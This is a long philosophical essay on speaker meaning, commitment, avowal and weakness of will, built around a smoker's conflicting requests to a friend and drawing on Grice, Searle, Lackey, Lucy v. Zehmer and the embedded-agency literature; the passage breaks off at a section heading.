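# What it means for a person to say something, or to act on a stated value, when the person is a physical system of many parts

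## The question, and an example that tests each answer

When a person says something, other people usually take the words to be that person's own and a fair guide to what the person wants. But a person is also a physical system of many parts. Those parts can push in different directions, and only some of them produce speech. Philosophers, psychologists and decision theorists have therefore asked what makes an utterance or a value the person's own, and how much others can learn about a speaker's values from a statement such as "I want to stop smoking". A part, in this sense, is any process within a person that can push speech or conduct in its own direction, such as a craving, a habit or a long-range plan, whether or not it is itself an agent.

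Take a smoker called Ana. At noon she tells a friend, "I want to stop smoking; don't give me a cigarette tonight." At eleven that night she tells the same friend, "Give me one." The friend hands one over and Ana smokes it. She is sober both times, nobody has tricked or threatened her, and at eleven she remembers what she said at noon.

The friend could not do what Ana asked at eleven without going against what Ana asked at noon. People who hear a story like this tend to reach for one of a few stock remarks. "That was the craving talking" is a remark about who spoke. "But she asked you not to" concerns what Ana did at noon by speaking. "She doesn't really want to stop" concerns her values. Ordinary talk slides between these as if they were one complaint, but they answer separate questions:

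1. Were the words hers at all? (authorship)
2. What act did she perform in saying them: a promise, a request, a report? (the act)
3. What do the words show about her values? (evidence)

Small changes to the example make the answers differ. Suppose Ana mumbles "give me one" in her sleep. She hasn't requested anything, and few people would call the words hers in any sense that matters, but a listener has learned something about her cravings. Or suppose she promises her doctor that she will stop, without intending to. The words are hers and she has made a promise, but they are nearly worthless as evidence of what she values. So a friend who establishes that Ana spoke for herself at noon and made a real request still has to answer the question about her values.

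### What Ana did by speaking

A speech act is what a speaker does in uttering words, such as asserting, promising or asking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* defines it more exactly as a type of act that one can perform by "speaker meaning" that one is doing so. Somebody who glances at a watch to let a companion know that they should leave means something in this sense, while somebody who glances at it only to learn the time does not. Promising, asserting and resigning fit this definition, but convincing and insulting do not, because nobody can convince or insult a listener just by meaning to.

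Philosophers split a speech act into content and force. The content is what the words represent, and the force is the kind of act the speaker performs with them. "You'll be more punctual in the future" has one content, but a manager who says it may be predicting, ordering or threatening. Words can also have the right form for an act but no force at all. In the encyclopedia's example, someone who mutters "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" while asleep has not promised anything.

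Ana's noon remark has two halves with different forces. "Don't give me a cigarette tonight" is a request, or perhaps an instruction, and some listeners might also hear a promise in it. What she can undo at eleven depends on which it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that speakers can take back some of what they do with words, unlike a punch. A speaker may withdraw a claim, and a hearer may release a speaker from a promise. If Ana made an ordinary request at noon, then "Give me one" cancels it. If she made her friend a promise, she needs the friend's agreement to get out of it. And if she meant the noon instruction to outlast any later request, it is not obvious that she has the authority to cancel it at eleven. She may have acquired a commitment at noon, which lets other people hold her to what she said, whatever she felt when she said it.

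"I want to stop smoking" is an avowal, a first-person statement of one's own attitude. Listeners normally presume that avowals are true. If Ana says she is happy, it would ordinarily be odd to ask her whether she really feels happy. But an avowal can be false even when the speaker is sincere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) describes Kate, who trusts her mother but believes she doesn't, because a therapist she trusts told her so. Ana might similarly say she wants to stop smoking because a doctor she respects has persuaded her that she wants to.

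An avowal may also do more than describe. According to the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the philosopher Victoria McGeer argues that a person who says "I want to go to the beach" takes on a practical obligation to act accordingly, for instance by going when the chance comes, or else to let people know that the want has changed. If McGeer is right, Ana's description of herself at noon may have been accurate, and the cigarette at eleven may have been a failure to live up to it.

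### What Ana wants, intends and values

At eleven Ana wants a cigarette, but that doesn't mean she values smoking. A desire is a pull towards something, an intention is a plan a person has settled on, and a value is something a person treats as worth pursuing or respecting. Theories differ over what treating something that way consists in. Alfred Mele, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) surveys, holds that how strongly a person wants something may not match how highly they rate it. One reason he gives is that a reward close at hand can move people more than the value they place on it when they reflect. A cigarette in a friend's pocket at eleven is much closer than one imagined at noon.

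Akrasia is acting against one's own judgement of what is best. Donald Davidson's definition has three conditions, and Ana meets them all. She takes the cigarette intentionally, she believes she could do something else instead, and she judges that the alternative would be better, all things considered. She must hold that judgement when she takes the cigarette. If by eleven she has concluded that one cigarette will do no harm, she has changed her mind, which is not akrasia.

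Ana may still have shown weakness of will in another sense. Richard Holton uses the phrase for unreasonably abandoning a resolution, which is an intention formed specifically to resist inclinations the person expects to feel later. Ana's remark at noon looks very much like a resolution that she recruited a friend to enforce. The friend cannot tell by watching whether Ana is akratic or has changed her mind, because she would say the same words and smoke the same cigarette in either case.

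Some philosophers have denied that akrasia ever happens. R. M. Hare argued that sincerely judging that you ought to do something involves telling yourself to do it, and that nobody sincerely accepts such a command and then disobeys it while able to obey. On this view, if Ana could have refused the cigarette she took, she did not really think at that moment that she ought to refuse it. Hare would explain her apparent akrasia by saying either that the craving left her unable to refuse, or that her "ought" only reported what most people, or the recognised authorities, would say.

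Both things do happen, but they probably don't cover every case. J. L. Austin imagined taking two portions of ice cream at a college dinner when there was one for each guest, without snatching or losing control. Michael Bratman described Sam, who is well into a bottle of wine and tells a visitor flatly that it would be best to abstain and that he is drinking anyway. Nothing suggests that Sam is quoting somebody else's opinion. If Ana is like Sam, we can't tell from her smoking alone what she thinks best.

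Economists and decision theorists describe the same gap with another pair of terms. A stated preference is what a person says they would choose or want, and a revealed preference is what their actual choices suggest they want. Ana's requests at noon and at eleven do not divide neatly between the two. "Give me one," at eleven, is also something she said. Asking a friend at noon to withhold cigarettes is also something she did, and because this choice had a foreseeable downside for her later in the evening, it suggests that she preferred to have somebody stop her. Someone who looks only at her conduct will therefore still find evidence on both sides.

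The cigarette example can mislead because most readers think Ana would be better off without it, which inclines them to treat the noon speaker as the real one. In other cases, the considered judgement is the worse guide. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but cannot bring himself to do it. Nomy Arpaly describes a student, Emily, who has always judged it best to finish her doctorate in chemistry. She has very good reasons to leave, but each time she reconsiders, she discounts her growing restlessness and sadness. If she leaves on impulse, she does the sensible thing against her considered judgement. A rule that always favours the calm, reflective statement would permit Ana's friend to keep the cigarettes, but it would also require Huck's friends to help him turn Jim in.

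### People as embedded agents

The usual models of rational choice can represent little of this, because they treat the agent as a single thing outside the world it acts on. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, two researchers on the theory of artificial agents, illustrate this in *Embedded Agency* (2019) with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, and he can treat himself as indivisible because he is not part of the game he is thinking about. Emmy, like everyone in real life, is inside the world she is trying to change.

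Embedded agents like Emmy differ from Alexei in four connected ways. They have no well-defined channels for input and output. They are smaller than their surroundings, so they cannot hold a complete model of those surroundings. They can reason about themselves and alter themselves. They are made of the same kind of stuff as everything around them, and their parts can work against each other. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this internal conflict with an agent that wants to save the world, decides that it needs money, and sets up a sub-agent that cares only about money. The agent now contains two goals, and the sub-agent may produce plans that make money but harm the world.

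Ana is embedded in all four ways. At noon she arranges something in her surroundings to block her later self, much as she would block a draughty window. It is unclear whether the friend's memory of the noon request is part of her surroundings or part of her own means of self-control. The comparison with a designed machine is limited, because Demski and Garrabrant want to know how to build an agent whose parts do not work against each other, and nobody can redesign Ana. Anyone who tried to make her parts work together would first have to decide which of them the others should follow.

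John Wentworth, also a researcher on agency, made a similar observation in December 2019, in a post on the online forum LessWrong arguing that humans are embedded agents too. The forum's index page *Embedded Agency* lists his post and describes the problem as one about people as well as the agents they create. Wentworth was considering a machine that must work out what a person wants. He described why this is harder than it sounds: people prefer different things drunk and sober, they sincerely take on the values of those around them, and their subsystems do not always want the same things. He doubted that any one subsystem holds a person's "true" values.

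A reader of the post recast each of its problems as a question of definition. Wentworth's claim that humans have no well-defined output channel became the question of what it means for a person to "say" something. The case of drinking became a question about what counts as a valid profession of one's values, and akrasia became a question about what a person is, given that people consist of disparate parts. Wentworth only partly agreed. He thought it misleading to treat the problems as a matter of drawing boundaries around words, since nobody yet had the right framework for drawing them. He hoped for a theory that would do for "values" and "people" what game theory had done for strategic behaviour. Another reader expected common sense to be enough. Ana's friend gives some reason to doubt this, since the friend presumably has adequate common sense and might well not know what to do at eleven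 o'clock.

The idea of a divided person is much older. In Book IV of the *Republic*, Plato argues that the same thing cannot do opposite things at the same time and in the same respect. Since some people are thirsty and yet refuse to drink, he concludes that the soul must have more than one part, and he names three: reason, spirit (the source of anger and pride) and appetite. In the *Protagoras*, his Socrates argues, as Hare later did, that nobody who knows or believes a better course is open carries on with a worse one. We still have to choose between these two explanations. Either Ana is divided at eleven, or she no longer holds the opinion she held at noon.

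### Five families of answer

Modern answers fall into five families, which do not all address the same one of the three questions.

- Theories of speech acts look to the dealings between speaker and hearer, and hold that what Ana says depends on what she intends her friend to recognise, or on what she becomes answerable for by speaking.
- Theories of identification hold that a motive is Ana's own, and not merely a force within her, when she stands in the right relation to it, for example by endorsing it on reflection.
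- Pattern theories hold that Ana's values are whatever makes the best sense of everything she says, does and feels, taken together.
- Multi-agent theories treat Ana as something like a group, whose members compete, bargain or reach joint decisions.
- Interpreter theories hold that the part of Ana that talks has only limited access to the rest of her, and explains her conduct much as an observer would.

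## Saying as intending to communicate, and saying as taking on a commitment

Philosophers of language have two main accounts of what it takes for a person to say something. On the intention account, Ana says something when she openly intends her words to affect a listener's mind in a particular way. On the commitment account, she says something when her words change what other people may hold her to. The two accounts agree about most ordinary talk. They can differ when a speaker is joking, lying, drunk or at odds with herself, as Ana is at eleven o'clock.

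### What a speaker has to intend

Paul Grice gave the intention account its modern form in *Meaning* (1957), which begins by separating two uses of the verb "mean". "Those spots mean measles" can't be true if the patient doesn't have measles. Three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full, and they still mean that if the conductor has made a mistake. The rings also differ from the spots in that somebody meant something by them. Grice wanted to define this second kind of meaning in terms of what people intend.

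Grice reached his definition by finding counterexamples to simpler ones. If meaning something were just intending to produce a belief in somebody, then a man who leaves B's handkerchief at the scene of a murder, hoping the detective will suspect B, would mean by the handkerchief that B is the murderer. He doesn't mean that, so Grice also required the speaker to intend the audience to recognise his intention. But this is still too weak. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he intends her to believe that John is dead, and he presumably intends her to recognise that intention. Yet he has shown her that John is dead rather than told her, because the head would convince her whatever she thought about his intentions.

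Grice found the missing ingredient by comparing a photograph with a drawing. If someone shows Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X, Mr X will grow suspicious, and he would have done so if he had come across the photograph by accident. A drawing of the same scene will have that effect only if he thinks the artist is trying to inform him and isn't just doodling. With the drawing, his recognition of the intention helps to produce the belief. So Ana means something by an utterance when she intends:

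1. that her listener respond in a certain way, for instance by believing or doing something;
2. that the listener recognise that she intends this;
3. that this recognition be part of the listener's reason for responding.

The word "reason" in the third clause excludes some odd cases. Grice imagined a person who blushes whenever he recognises a special grunt as an attempt to make him blush. Grice thought the grunt would mean nothing, because the person can't control his blushing. Ana's friend can choose whether to hand over a cigarette, so "Give me one" satisfies the clause.

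Grice added that only a speaker's primary intention counts towards what the speaker means, a restriction that matters a good deal for divided speakers. If I give a man some information to get him to do something, I mean the information, and my plan for him isn't part of the meaning. At eleven, Ana's primary intention is to get her friend to give her a cigarette. She may want it to calm her nerves, end a craving or spite her doctor, but those reasons aren't part of what she means.

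### Austin's levels and Searle's conditions

J. L. Austin, in lectures published as *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), distinguished three kinds of act within one utterance. When Ana utters the words "Give me one" with their ordinary sense, she performs a locutionary act. In uttering them she also makes a request, which is an illocutionary act. By uttering them she may perform a perlocutionary act, such as getting a cigarette or annoying her friend. Ana has made her request even if her friend refuses. Convincing somebody is also a perlocutionary act, and a speaker can't do it just by meaning to.

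Austin also distinguished two ways a speech act can go wrong. In a misfire, the speaker fails to perform the act. A bystander who announces a name for somebody else's ship hasn't named it, and a person who offers a bet that nobody accepts hasn't bet. In an abuse, the speaker performs the act but falls short of its standards. Ana's insincere promise to her doctor would be an abuse.

John Searle worked out the conditions for promising in detail in *Speech Acts* (1969). Leaving aside general requirements, such as a shared language, Ana promises her friend that she won't smoke tonight only if:

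- she speaks of her own future conduct;
- the friend would prefer her to keep to it, and she believes so;
- it is not already obvious to both of them that she would do it anyway;
- she intends to do it;
- she intends her words to put her under an obligation to do it;
- she intends the friend to recognise this from the meaning of the words.

The fourth condition would rule out insincere promises, so Searle gave a weaker version. It requires only that the speaker intend her words to make her responsible for intending to do what she promises. He called the condition about obligation the essential one. His theory is therefore something of a hybrid, because it explains promising by the speaker's intentions, but what she intends is to be bound.

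### Words without a speaker, and a speaker in two minds

The intention account explains how words can come out of a person without the person saying anything. A sleeper who mumbles "give me one" isn't trying to get a listener to do something. A person with Tourette syndrome may shout an insult at a stranger without wanting the stranger to think anything. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, somebody who sings "I promise to meet you tomorrow for lunch" in the shower for the pleasure of the sound hasn't promised, even if the other person overhears. In each case some part of the person has produced a well-formed sentence, but the person hasn't tried to communicate with it.

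Grice's account also does not require anyone to examine the speaker's mind directly. He denied that he was "peopling all our talking life with armies of complicated psychological occurrences". Listeners normally assume that speakers intend what people usually intend by such words. Where there is doubt, they look at the context, which is how they can tell that a man who shouts for a "pump" at a fire does not want a bicycle pump.

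But Grice's definition refers to a speaker, and he took it for granted that we know what counts as the speaker. Suppose Ana and her friend quarrel later that night. Ana says, "You've never cared about me," and, before the friend can answer, "I didn't mean that." Some part of her seems to satisfy all three clauses of the definition: it chose the words, aimed them at the friend and relied on the friend's seeing that they were supposed to hurt. Another part disowned the remark within seconds and would have stopped it if it had been quicker. Did Ana mean the remark?

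One answer is that the intention is Ana's if the right states of hers caused the words. This borrows from the causal theory of action, according to which an event is a person's action if her own desires and beliefs bring it about in a suitable way. But it assumes that we can already tell which desires are her own. We could instead ask Ana what she meant. Grice noticed, however, that when people ask a speaker this afterwards, the answer is sometimes "not based on what he remembers but is more like a decision" about how to take the words. He was thinking of philosophers who have to explain their own unclear passages, and he considered the case too special to matter much. It is less special for a divided speaker. If Ana's "I didn't mean that" is a decision, her friend learns from it how she now wants the remark to be taken, and perhaps nothing about the intention behind it.

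Grice's example of the letter supports the same point. A man plans to throw a letter in the dustbin but takes it to the post instead. As he lifts his hand, he "comes to". Grice allows him to say either that he didn't intend this at all or that he must have been intending to post it, and gives no rule for choosing between them.

The intention theorist's best response is to narrow the problem. Most inner conflict is about a speaker's further aims, which Grice sets aside by considering only the primary intention. Part of Ana wants to give up smoking, but that doesn't cast doubt on whether she was asking for a cigarette at eleven, so she meant the request. The problem remains for blurted remarks, where the intention to communicate is itself in dispute. For these, the intention account needs an independent way of telling which intentions are the person's, and Grice doesn't supply one.

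### Keeping a record of what people have said

Commitment theorists look at how an utterance changes the speaker's standing with other people, rather than searching for the right intention. Charles Hamblin, in *Fallacies* (1970), modelled a discussion as a game in which each player has a commitment store, a running list of statements the player has publicly accepted. In one version of the game, a statement goes into the speaker's store, and also into the hearer's unless the hearer denies it, declines to accept it or asks for reasons. A player can remove a statement by saying "no commitment". Anyone who follows the discussion can work out what is in each store, and a store may contain statements that contradict each other or that the player never believed. Douglas Walton describes Hamblin's set of commitments as a kind of persona, which others reconstruct from what a participant says and does.

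Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), replaced Hamblin's lists with scorecards, on which each participant tracks what everyone, including herself, is committed to and entitled to. A person who asserts something takes on a duty to justify it if challenged, and gives others permission to repeat it on her authority. She is also committed to what follows from her assertion. If Ana says she hasn't smoked since Sunday, she is committed to the claim that she didn't smoke on Tuesday, even if she never thought about Tuesday. There is no official scorer, so Ana and her friend may honestly keep different scores of the same conversation.

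Bart Geurts has a sparer theory, which Harris (2019), in *Intention and commitment in speech acts*, sets out in order to attack it. Geurts treats a commitment as a relation between two people and a proposition, written $C_{a,b}\,p$. In words, *a* must answer to *b* for any conduct that doesn't fit with *p*'s being true. So *b* is entitled to act on *p*, and may hold *a* responsible for the consequences if *p* turns out to be false. Some commitments also set a goal, and Geurts uses this to sort speech acts:

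| Act | What the speaker is committed to |
|---|---|
| Asserting | acting as if *p* is true, with no goal attached |
| Promising | the goal that the speaker will do something |
| Directing, which includes requesting | the goal that the hearer will do something |

A person can have such a commitment without suspecting it. Geurts also allows for private commitments, which are commitments to oneself, where *a* and *b* are the same person. A private commitment with a goal is an aspect of an intention, and one without a goal is an aspect of a belief.

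None of these theories assigns commitments separately to each part of a person. If a craving drives Ana's request at eleven while the rest of her is appalled, the request is still hers, as is the one she made at noon. The theories also clarify the quarrel, in which Ana said that her friend had never cared about her. "I didn't mean that" withdraws the remark from then on, but an apology would be in order because she did say it.

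### A farm sold as a joke

Contract law has long worked much this way. Under the objective theory of contract, a court asks what a reasonable person would take someone's words and conduct to mean, and disregards private reservations. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law, defines a promise as a "manifestation of intention" that justifies the other party in understanding that a commitment has been made (reproduced in CALI's teaching text *What is a Promise?*).

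The standard teaching case began on the Saturday before Christmas in 1952. W. O. Lucy went into a restaurant in McKenney, Virginia, and bet its owner, A. H. Zehmer, that he wouldn't take $50,000 for his farm. Zehmer had bought it more than ten years earlier for $11,000. Both men had been drinking, and Zehmer later said he was "high as a Georgia pine". By Lucy's account, they talked for thirty or forty minutes. Zehmer wrote an agreement to sell on the back of a restaurant check, then tore it up and wrote another that began with "We", because his wife, Ida, also had to sign. She signed, but according to Zehmer only after he told her, out of Lucy's hearing, that he was just needling Lucy. Lucy put the paper in his pocket and offered five dollars to seal the bargain. Zehmer testified that he refused the money and called the deal "beer and liquor talking". Lucy remembered him saying that no money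 was needed because Lucy already had the signed agreement.

The trial court dismissed Lucy's suit. Writing for the Supreme Court of Appeals of Virginia in *Lucy v. Zehmer*, Buchanan (1954) reversed the dismissal and held that the Zehmers had to go through with the sale. The judges thought the evidence pointed to a serious deal. But Buchanan added that the deal would have been binding even if Zehmer had been joking, because he had kept the joke from Lucy, who had good reason to take him seriously. A party's undisclosed intention matters only when the other party knows about it.

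"Beer and liquor talking" is the same sort of remark as "that was the craving talking", and it didn't help Zehmer's case. The judges considered his drinking only to decide whether he was too drunk to understand what he was signing and its consequences, and his own lawyer conceded that he wasn't. They were not concerned with which of his motives was strongest when he signed.

Zehmer said the paper was a bluff to force Lucy to admit that he didn't have $50,000. Such a bluff works only if the other man takes the offer seriously, so Zehmer presumably intended Lucy to believe that he was willing to sell, and to believe it because he seemed to be saying so. By Grice's three clauses, he meant the paper as an offer, though an insincere one. So on Zehmer's own account, the case isn't quite the simple example of outward meaning prevailing over inner intention that people often take it to be.

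A better test would be a seller who thinks he is obviously joking and a buyer who reasonably misses the joke. Buchanan's rule binds that seller, whereas on the intention account he never made an offer. Even then, the judges' reasons may not carry over to philosophy. Within two days Lucy had brought in his brother to pay half the price and hired a lawyer to examine the title, and courts have an obvious interest in protecting people who rely on signed papers. Such reliance is a good reason to enforce the sale, but it doesn't explain what it is to say something. The case shows only that people can make offers and hold each other to them without first finding out whether anybody was in two minds.

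### Speaking for a group that disagrees

An organisation can even say things that none of its members thinks. Lackey (2017), in *Group Assertion*, gives three conditions for a group to assert something through a spokesperson. The spokesperson must reasonably intend to convey it, have the authority to speak for the group on that range of subjects, and speak in virtue of that authority.

In Lackey's main example, the tobacco company Philip Morris hires a spokesperson and tells her that its official view is that smoking is safe, no matter what. At a press conference, somebody asks whether smoking causes disease X, which no member of the company has ever heard of. The spokesperson answers that smoking doesn't cause it. Lackey concludes that Philip Morris has asserted this, although none of its members believes it or has even considered it. She also holds that the spokesperson herself has asserted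 nothing, because sincerity would be a fault in her job and anyone who wants to challenge the claim should take it up with the company.

Lackey argues that a group can say something without having a single view, so whether it can form one by something like majority voting among its members is a separate problem. A spokesperson speaks for the group as long as she stays within her role, even if she does the job badly. Suppose Philip Morris's spokesperson didn't listen at board meetings and announces that the company agrees that smoking causes emphysema. The company has said so, and will have to take it back. If she announces that the company's favourite film is *Citizen Kane*, when her authority covers only the safety of smoking, she has spoken for herself. Lackey draws a rough parallel with individuals. A person who says something unfortunate under hypnosis has asserted nothing and can disown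 the words completely. A person who says it drunk has asserted it, and may have to retract it and apologise in the morning. Ana is sober, so she has even less room to disown her words than the drunk person does.

The parallel is imperfect in one respect. A company's spokesperson gets her authority from something like a contract, a vote or custom, but nobody appoints the part of Ana that produces speech. Lackey describes a protester, Mary, who on the first day gives reporters her own view of what the protesters want. After enough days on which nobody objects, she is speaking for all of them. Perhaps the part of Ana that produces speech also has authority by default, since any other part of her could correct it only by using the same mouth.

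Lackey's conditions are also disputed. Marsili (2023), in *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, argues that they fail to distinguish assertions from other speech acts. Garibay Garcia, in *Authority and group assertion*, rejects the now standard division of group assertions into those that members coordinate among themselves and those that a spokesperson makes for them. Both disagreements are about how groups assert things, and neither gives much support to the view that a speaker has to be of one mind.

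A speaker can be of several minds, but still needs some way of deciding whose words count as the speaker's own. Lackey imagines that she and her husband each hire a lawyer to represent her in the same lawsuit, unaware that the other has done so. One lawyer says that she wants to settle and the other says that she doesn't. Lackey thinks somebody has to resolve which lawyer has the authority to speak for her before anyone can determine what she has asserted. Ana's case is easier, because she made both requests herself, eleven hours apart.

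### Who is fit to be bound

A commitment has to belong to someone fit to have it, which causes some trouble for the commitment account. A guest who hears a sleeper say "I promise" through a thin wall might reasonably mistake it for a real promise, and an involuntary jerk of the arm at an auction can look exactly like a bid. If outward meaning alone created commitments, the sleeper would be bound by his promise and the man at the auction by his bid. The Restatement blocks such results by requiring that people intend the conduct in question, and that they know or have reason to know that others may take it as agreement. Even a contract that passes this test may be voidable for fraud, duress or mistake, as Cooley Law School points out in its discussion of Zehmer's case. The commitment account therefore still relies on a modest amount of intention, and an intention theorist can fairly ask whose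 intention it is.

The commitment theorist can reply that fitness is a threshold that the whole person either meets or doesn't. The judges asked whether Zehmer could understand the document he was signing. At eleven o'clock, Ana knows what she is asking for, remembers what she said at noon and could have kept quiet. Having conflicting motives doesn't make her unfit; if it did, hardly anyone could promise anything. This reply seems right for Ana, but it is harder to defend for someone in severe withdrawal, and the idea of commitment doesn't settle where the threshold should lie.

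Harris raises a different objection, that a commitment nobody knows about has no effect on anything. Suppose a speaker commits herself to something, and then, through a shared delusion, she and her hearer both come to believe that she committed herself to the opposite. On Geurts's theory the original commitment might still stand, but both of them will act on the opposite one. Harris concludes that we ultimately have more reason to care what people believe about commitments than about the commitments themselves.

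Harris also doubts that Geurts can explain promises without bringing psychology back in. A person who tells an addiction counsellor "I am going to use drugs again. How can I stop myself?" is making a prediction. The first sentence could be a promise in another conversation, and Harris thinks the speaker's intention makes the difference. Geurts says that promises set goals but denies that goals have to be psychological, which Harris finds mysterious. A commitment theorist might answer that the counsellor can tell from the second sentence that the first is a prediction, without knowing which desire belongs to which part of the client.

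Geurts objects on empirical grounds that if speaking requires intentions about other people's minds, small children must be able to think about minds before they can talk properly, which he finds implausible. For a long time experiments seemed to support him, because children under four consistently failed the standard verbal tests of whether they could work out what somebody else believed. Harris replies that newer nonverbal tests have found signs of this ability in toddlers and even infants. Children also learn to handle indirect requests, deception and irony later than plain speech, which is roughly what we would expect if communication depended on reading minds. Harris doesn't regard this evidence as conclusive, and researchers still disagree about why the two kinds of test give different results.

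### Why an insincere promise binds

An insincere promise binds the person who makes it, which is a problem for the intention account. If promising meant revealing an intention, someone who didn't intend to keep her word would have nothing to reveal, and so would seem to have made no promise. Intention theorists answer that she need only intend the hearer to believe she will do what she says, and to believe it through recognising that she intends this. Even a liar intends that, so she has promised, but the theorists still have to explain why she is bound.

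Harris builds his explanation on Michael Bratman's theory of shared action. When two people bake a cake together, each intends that they do it through compatible plans. If one promises to add the vanilla but secretly plans not to, he knowingly makes their plans incompatible, contrary to their shared intention, and the other is entitled to rebuke him. Ordinary conversation is similar, except that the shared aim is to learn something. Harris says that a speaker who only pretends to join in also deserves criticism, because it is normally wrong to deceive people about whether one is cooperating with them. On his view, commitments result from acts of communication rather than constitute them.

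This explains the blame better than it explains the obligation to do what was promised. A person whose partner has deceived them is owed an apology and perhaps some compensation. But a person who has received a promise can usually ask for the thing promised, even if the promise was insincere, and the court awarded Lucy the farm. Harris calls his explanation a sketch, and he may be able to fill this in. But Searle's version, in which the speaker intends to put herself under an obligation, explains more directly why Lucy was entitled to the farm.

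### Telling as giving one's word

Richard Moran, in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, considers the same subject from the hearer's side. If Ana's friend finds ash on her coat, the friend has evidence that she has been smoking. Moran thinks that if Ana says "I've been smoking", she gives the friend a different kind of reason to believe it, though her statement might look like just another piece of fairly good evidence. Ana has freely taken responsibility for the truth of what she said, and by doing so she has made her words a reason to believe it. Nickel illustrates this kind of view with someone who believes a man called Frost when he says that Shakespeare's diaries are not in the library. This person trusts Frost rather than weighing his claim against other evidence. Unlike someone who relied on ash on a coat, the believer can refer anyone who later challenges the belief to Frost, who has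 to answer for it.

Moran's view also fills a gap in Grice's account. On the face of it, the fact that someone wants me to believe something gives me little reason to believe it, so it is unclear why recognising a speaker's intention should persuade anyone. Moran answers that the hearer recognises the speaker as openly accepting responsibility. On this view, the intention that matters is an intention to take on a commitment, which brings the two accounts closer together.

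Lackey is unconvinced by assurance theories. When a company testifies against its business partner, sceptical jurors may not think it has given them its assurance of anything, but it has surely testified. This example counts against any version of the theory in which an assurance exists only if the audience takes it as one. Moran's version seems less vulnerable to this objection because it emphasises what the speaker does. A more practical worry is that liars take responsibility for their words as readily as honest people do, so the hearer still has to judge whether to trust this speaker.

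When Ana says at noon "I want to stop smoking," she gives her word on something unusual, her own desire. She may be wrong about it, but she is better placed than anyone to live up to what she said. This is close to McGeer's idea that an avowal brings an obligation to act accordingly. Her friend can rely on her word, or can treat the sentence as evidence about her, like the number of cigarettes she smoked last week. If the friend does only the second, Ana might reasonably feel that she hasn't been believed.

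### Ana's two requests

At noon, Ana intended her friend to believe that she wanted to stop smoking and to plan on refusing her a cigarette that night. She intended the friend to do both because the friend recognized what she intended. At eleven that night, she intended the friend to give her a cigarette, again because the friend recognized that she was asking for one. Both utterances meet Grice's three clauses. The craving may well explain why Ana made the second request, but "that was the craving talking" is false if it means that she didn't make it.

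The commitment account leads to the same verdict and requires less inquiry into Ana. At noon she went on record as wanting to stop, which entitled her friend to act on that. In Geurts's terms, she also took on the goal of having her friend withhold cigarettes. At eleven she took on the opposite goal, and both are now on her record.

Whether the second request cancelled the first depends on how the friend could reasonably have understood Ana's words at noon. Harris points out that it makes sense to tell someone to arrive on time and then add that, if they don't, they should come in quietly by the back door. Ana could likewise have said, "Don't give me a cigarette tonight, and if I ask for one, refuse." If her tone and their history made it clear that she meant this, the friend had grounds to refuse at eleven. Otherwise, the later request probably replaced the earlier one. Either way, they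 can argue it out the next morning from what they both heard. Ana may regret having asked, or apologise for putting her friend in that position, but she can't claim that she wasn't the one who asked.

They could agree on all of this and still not know how much stopping matters to her. Buchanan attributed an intention to Zehmer for the purposes of the contract, and Zehmer would have owed Lucy the farm even if he had never wanted to sell it. Lackey finds a similar limit on what a spokesperson can do. A person can authorise a lawyer to speak, act and even lie for her, but she can't authorise anyone to believe or desire things on her behalf. If somebody asks Lackey where she wants to have dinner and she answers "Wherever my daughter wants to go", her daughter gets to choose the restaurant, but the daughter's desire does not become Lackey's. If the part of Ana that talks is anything like a spokesperson,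 it can make requests in her name that other people may hold her to, but it can't give her a value just by announcing one.

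## Which attitudes speak for the person

A lawyer can speak for a client because the client has authorised her to. Many philosophers have looked for a desire, judgement or policy with similar authority within a person, so that what it favours counts as what the person favours. If Ana has such an attitude, her friend's problem at eleven o'clock has a solution, at least in principle. Ana values what that attitude favours, and any motive that opposes it is only a force she has to contend with. Philosophers began looking for such an attitude partly because of a narrower puzzle about what it takes to act for a reason.

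### Acting on a value

Suppose Ana wants to stop smoking and says so. She gets through Tuesday evening without a cigarette because she fell asleep at eight. Her conduct fits her stated value, but she hasn't acted on it. On Wednesday her friend offers her a cigarette and she turns it down. The friend has only menthols, which Ana dislikes, so either that dislike or her wish to stop would justify the refusal. What makes it true that she refused because she wants to stop?

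Donald Davidson argued in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) that the reason a person acts on is the one that causes her to act. Such a reason always combines a favourable attitude towards actions of some sort, such as avoiding tobacco, with a belief that this action is of that sort (Speaks 2004, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, his main argument was that people have many reasons for what they do but act on only one of them, and that only causation can explain the difference. Many of his contemporaries thought that reasons couldn't cause anything, a consensus that Davidson largely reversed. In an example from *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they would have denied that Gilbert's decision to propose to Gertrude caused him to kneel.

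But causation isn't enough either. Davidson later described a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement they would justify, yet he didn't drop the man intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Suppose Ana wants to stop smoking so badly that her hand shakes and she drops her cigarette in a puddle. Her value has kept her from smoking it, but she hasn't acted on that value.

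The standard theory today therefore also requires that the right mental states cause the action "in the right way", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* puts it. Spelling out the right way has been the theory's most serious problem. Jennifer Hornsby, in *Agency and Alienation*, thinks we can manage without a strict definition. She considers a man whose attempt to raise his arm causes it to go up, but only because a neuroscientist intervenes between the attempt and the movement. She says the man didn't exercise his own capacity to raise his arm. She admits that this is circular as a definition, but it does describe the trouble. Similarly, we could say that Ana acts on her value when she exercises an ability to guide her actions by it. If her friend finds an ordinary cigarette after all, or a cigar, she will turn that down too, whereas nothing was guiding the shaking hand.

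### The resentment that ended a friendship

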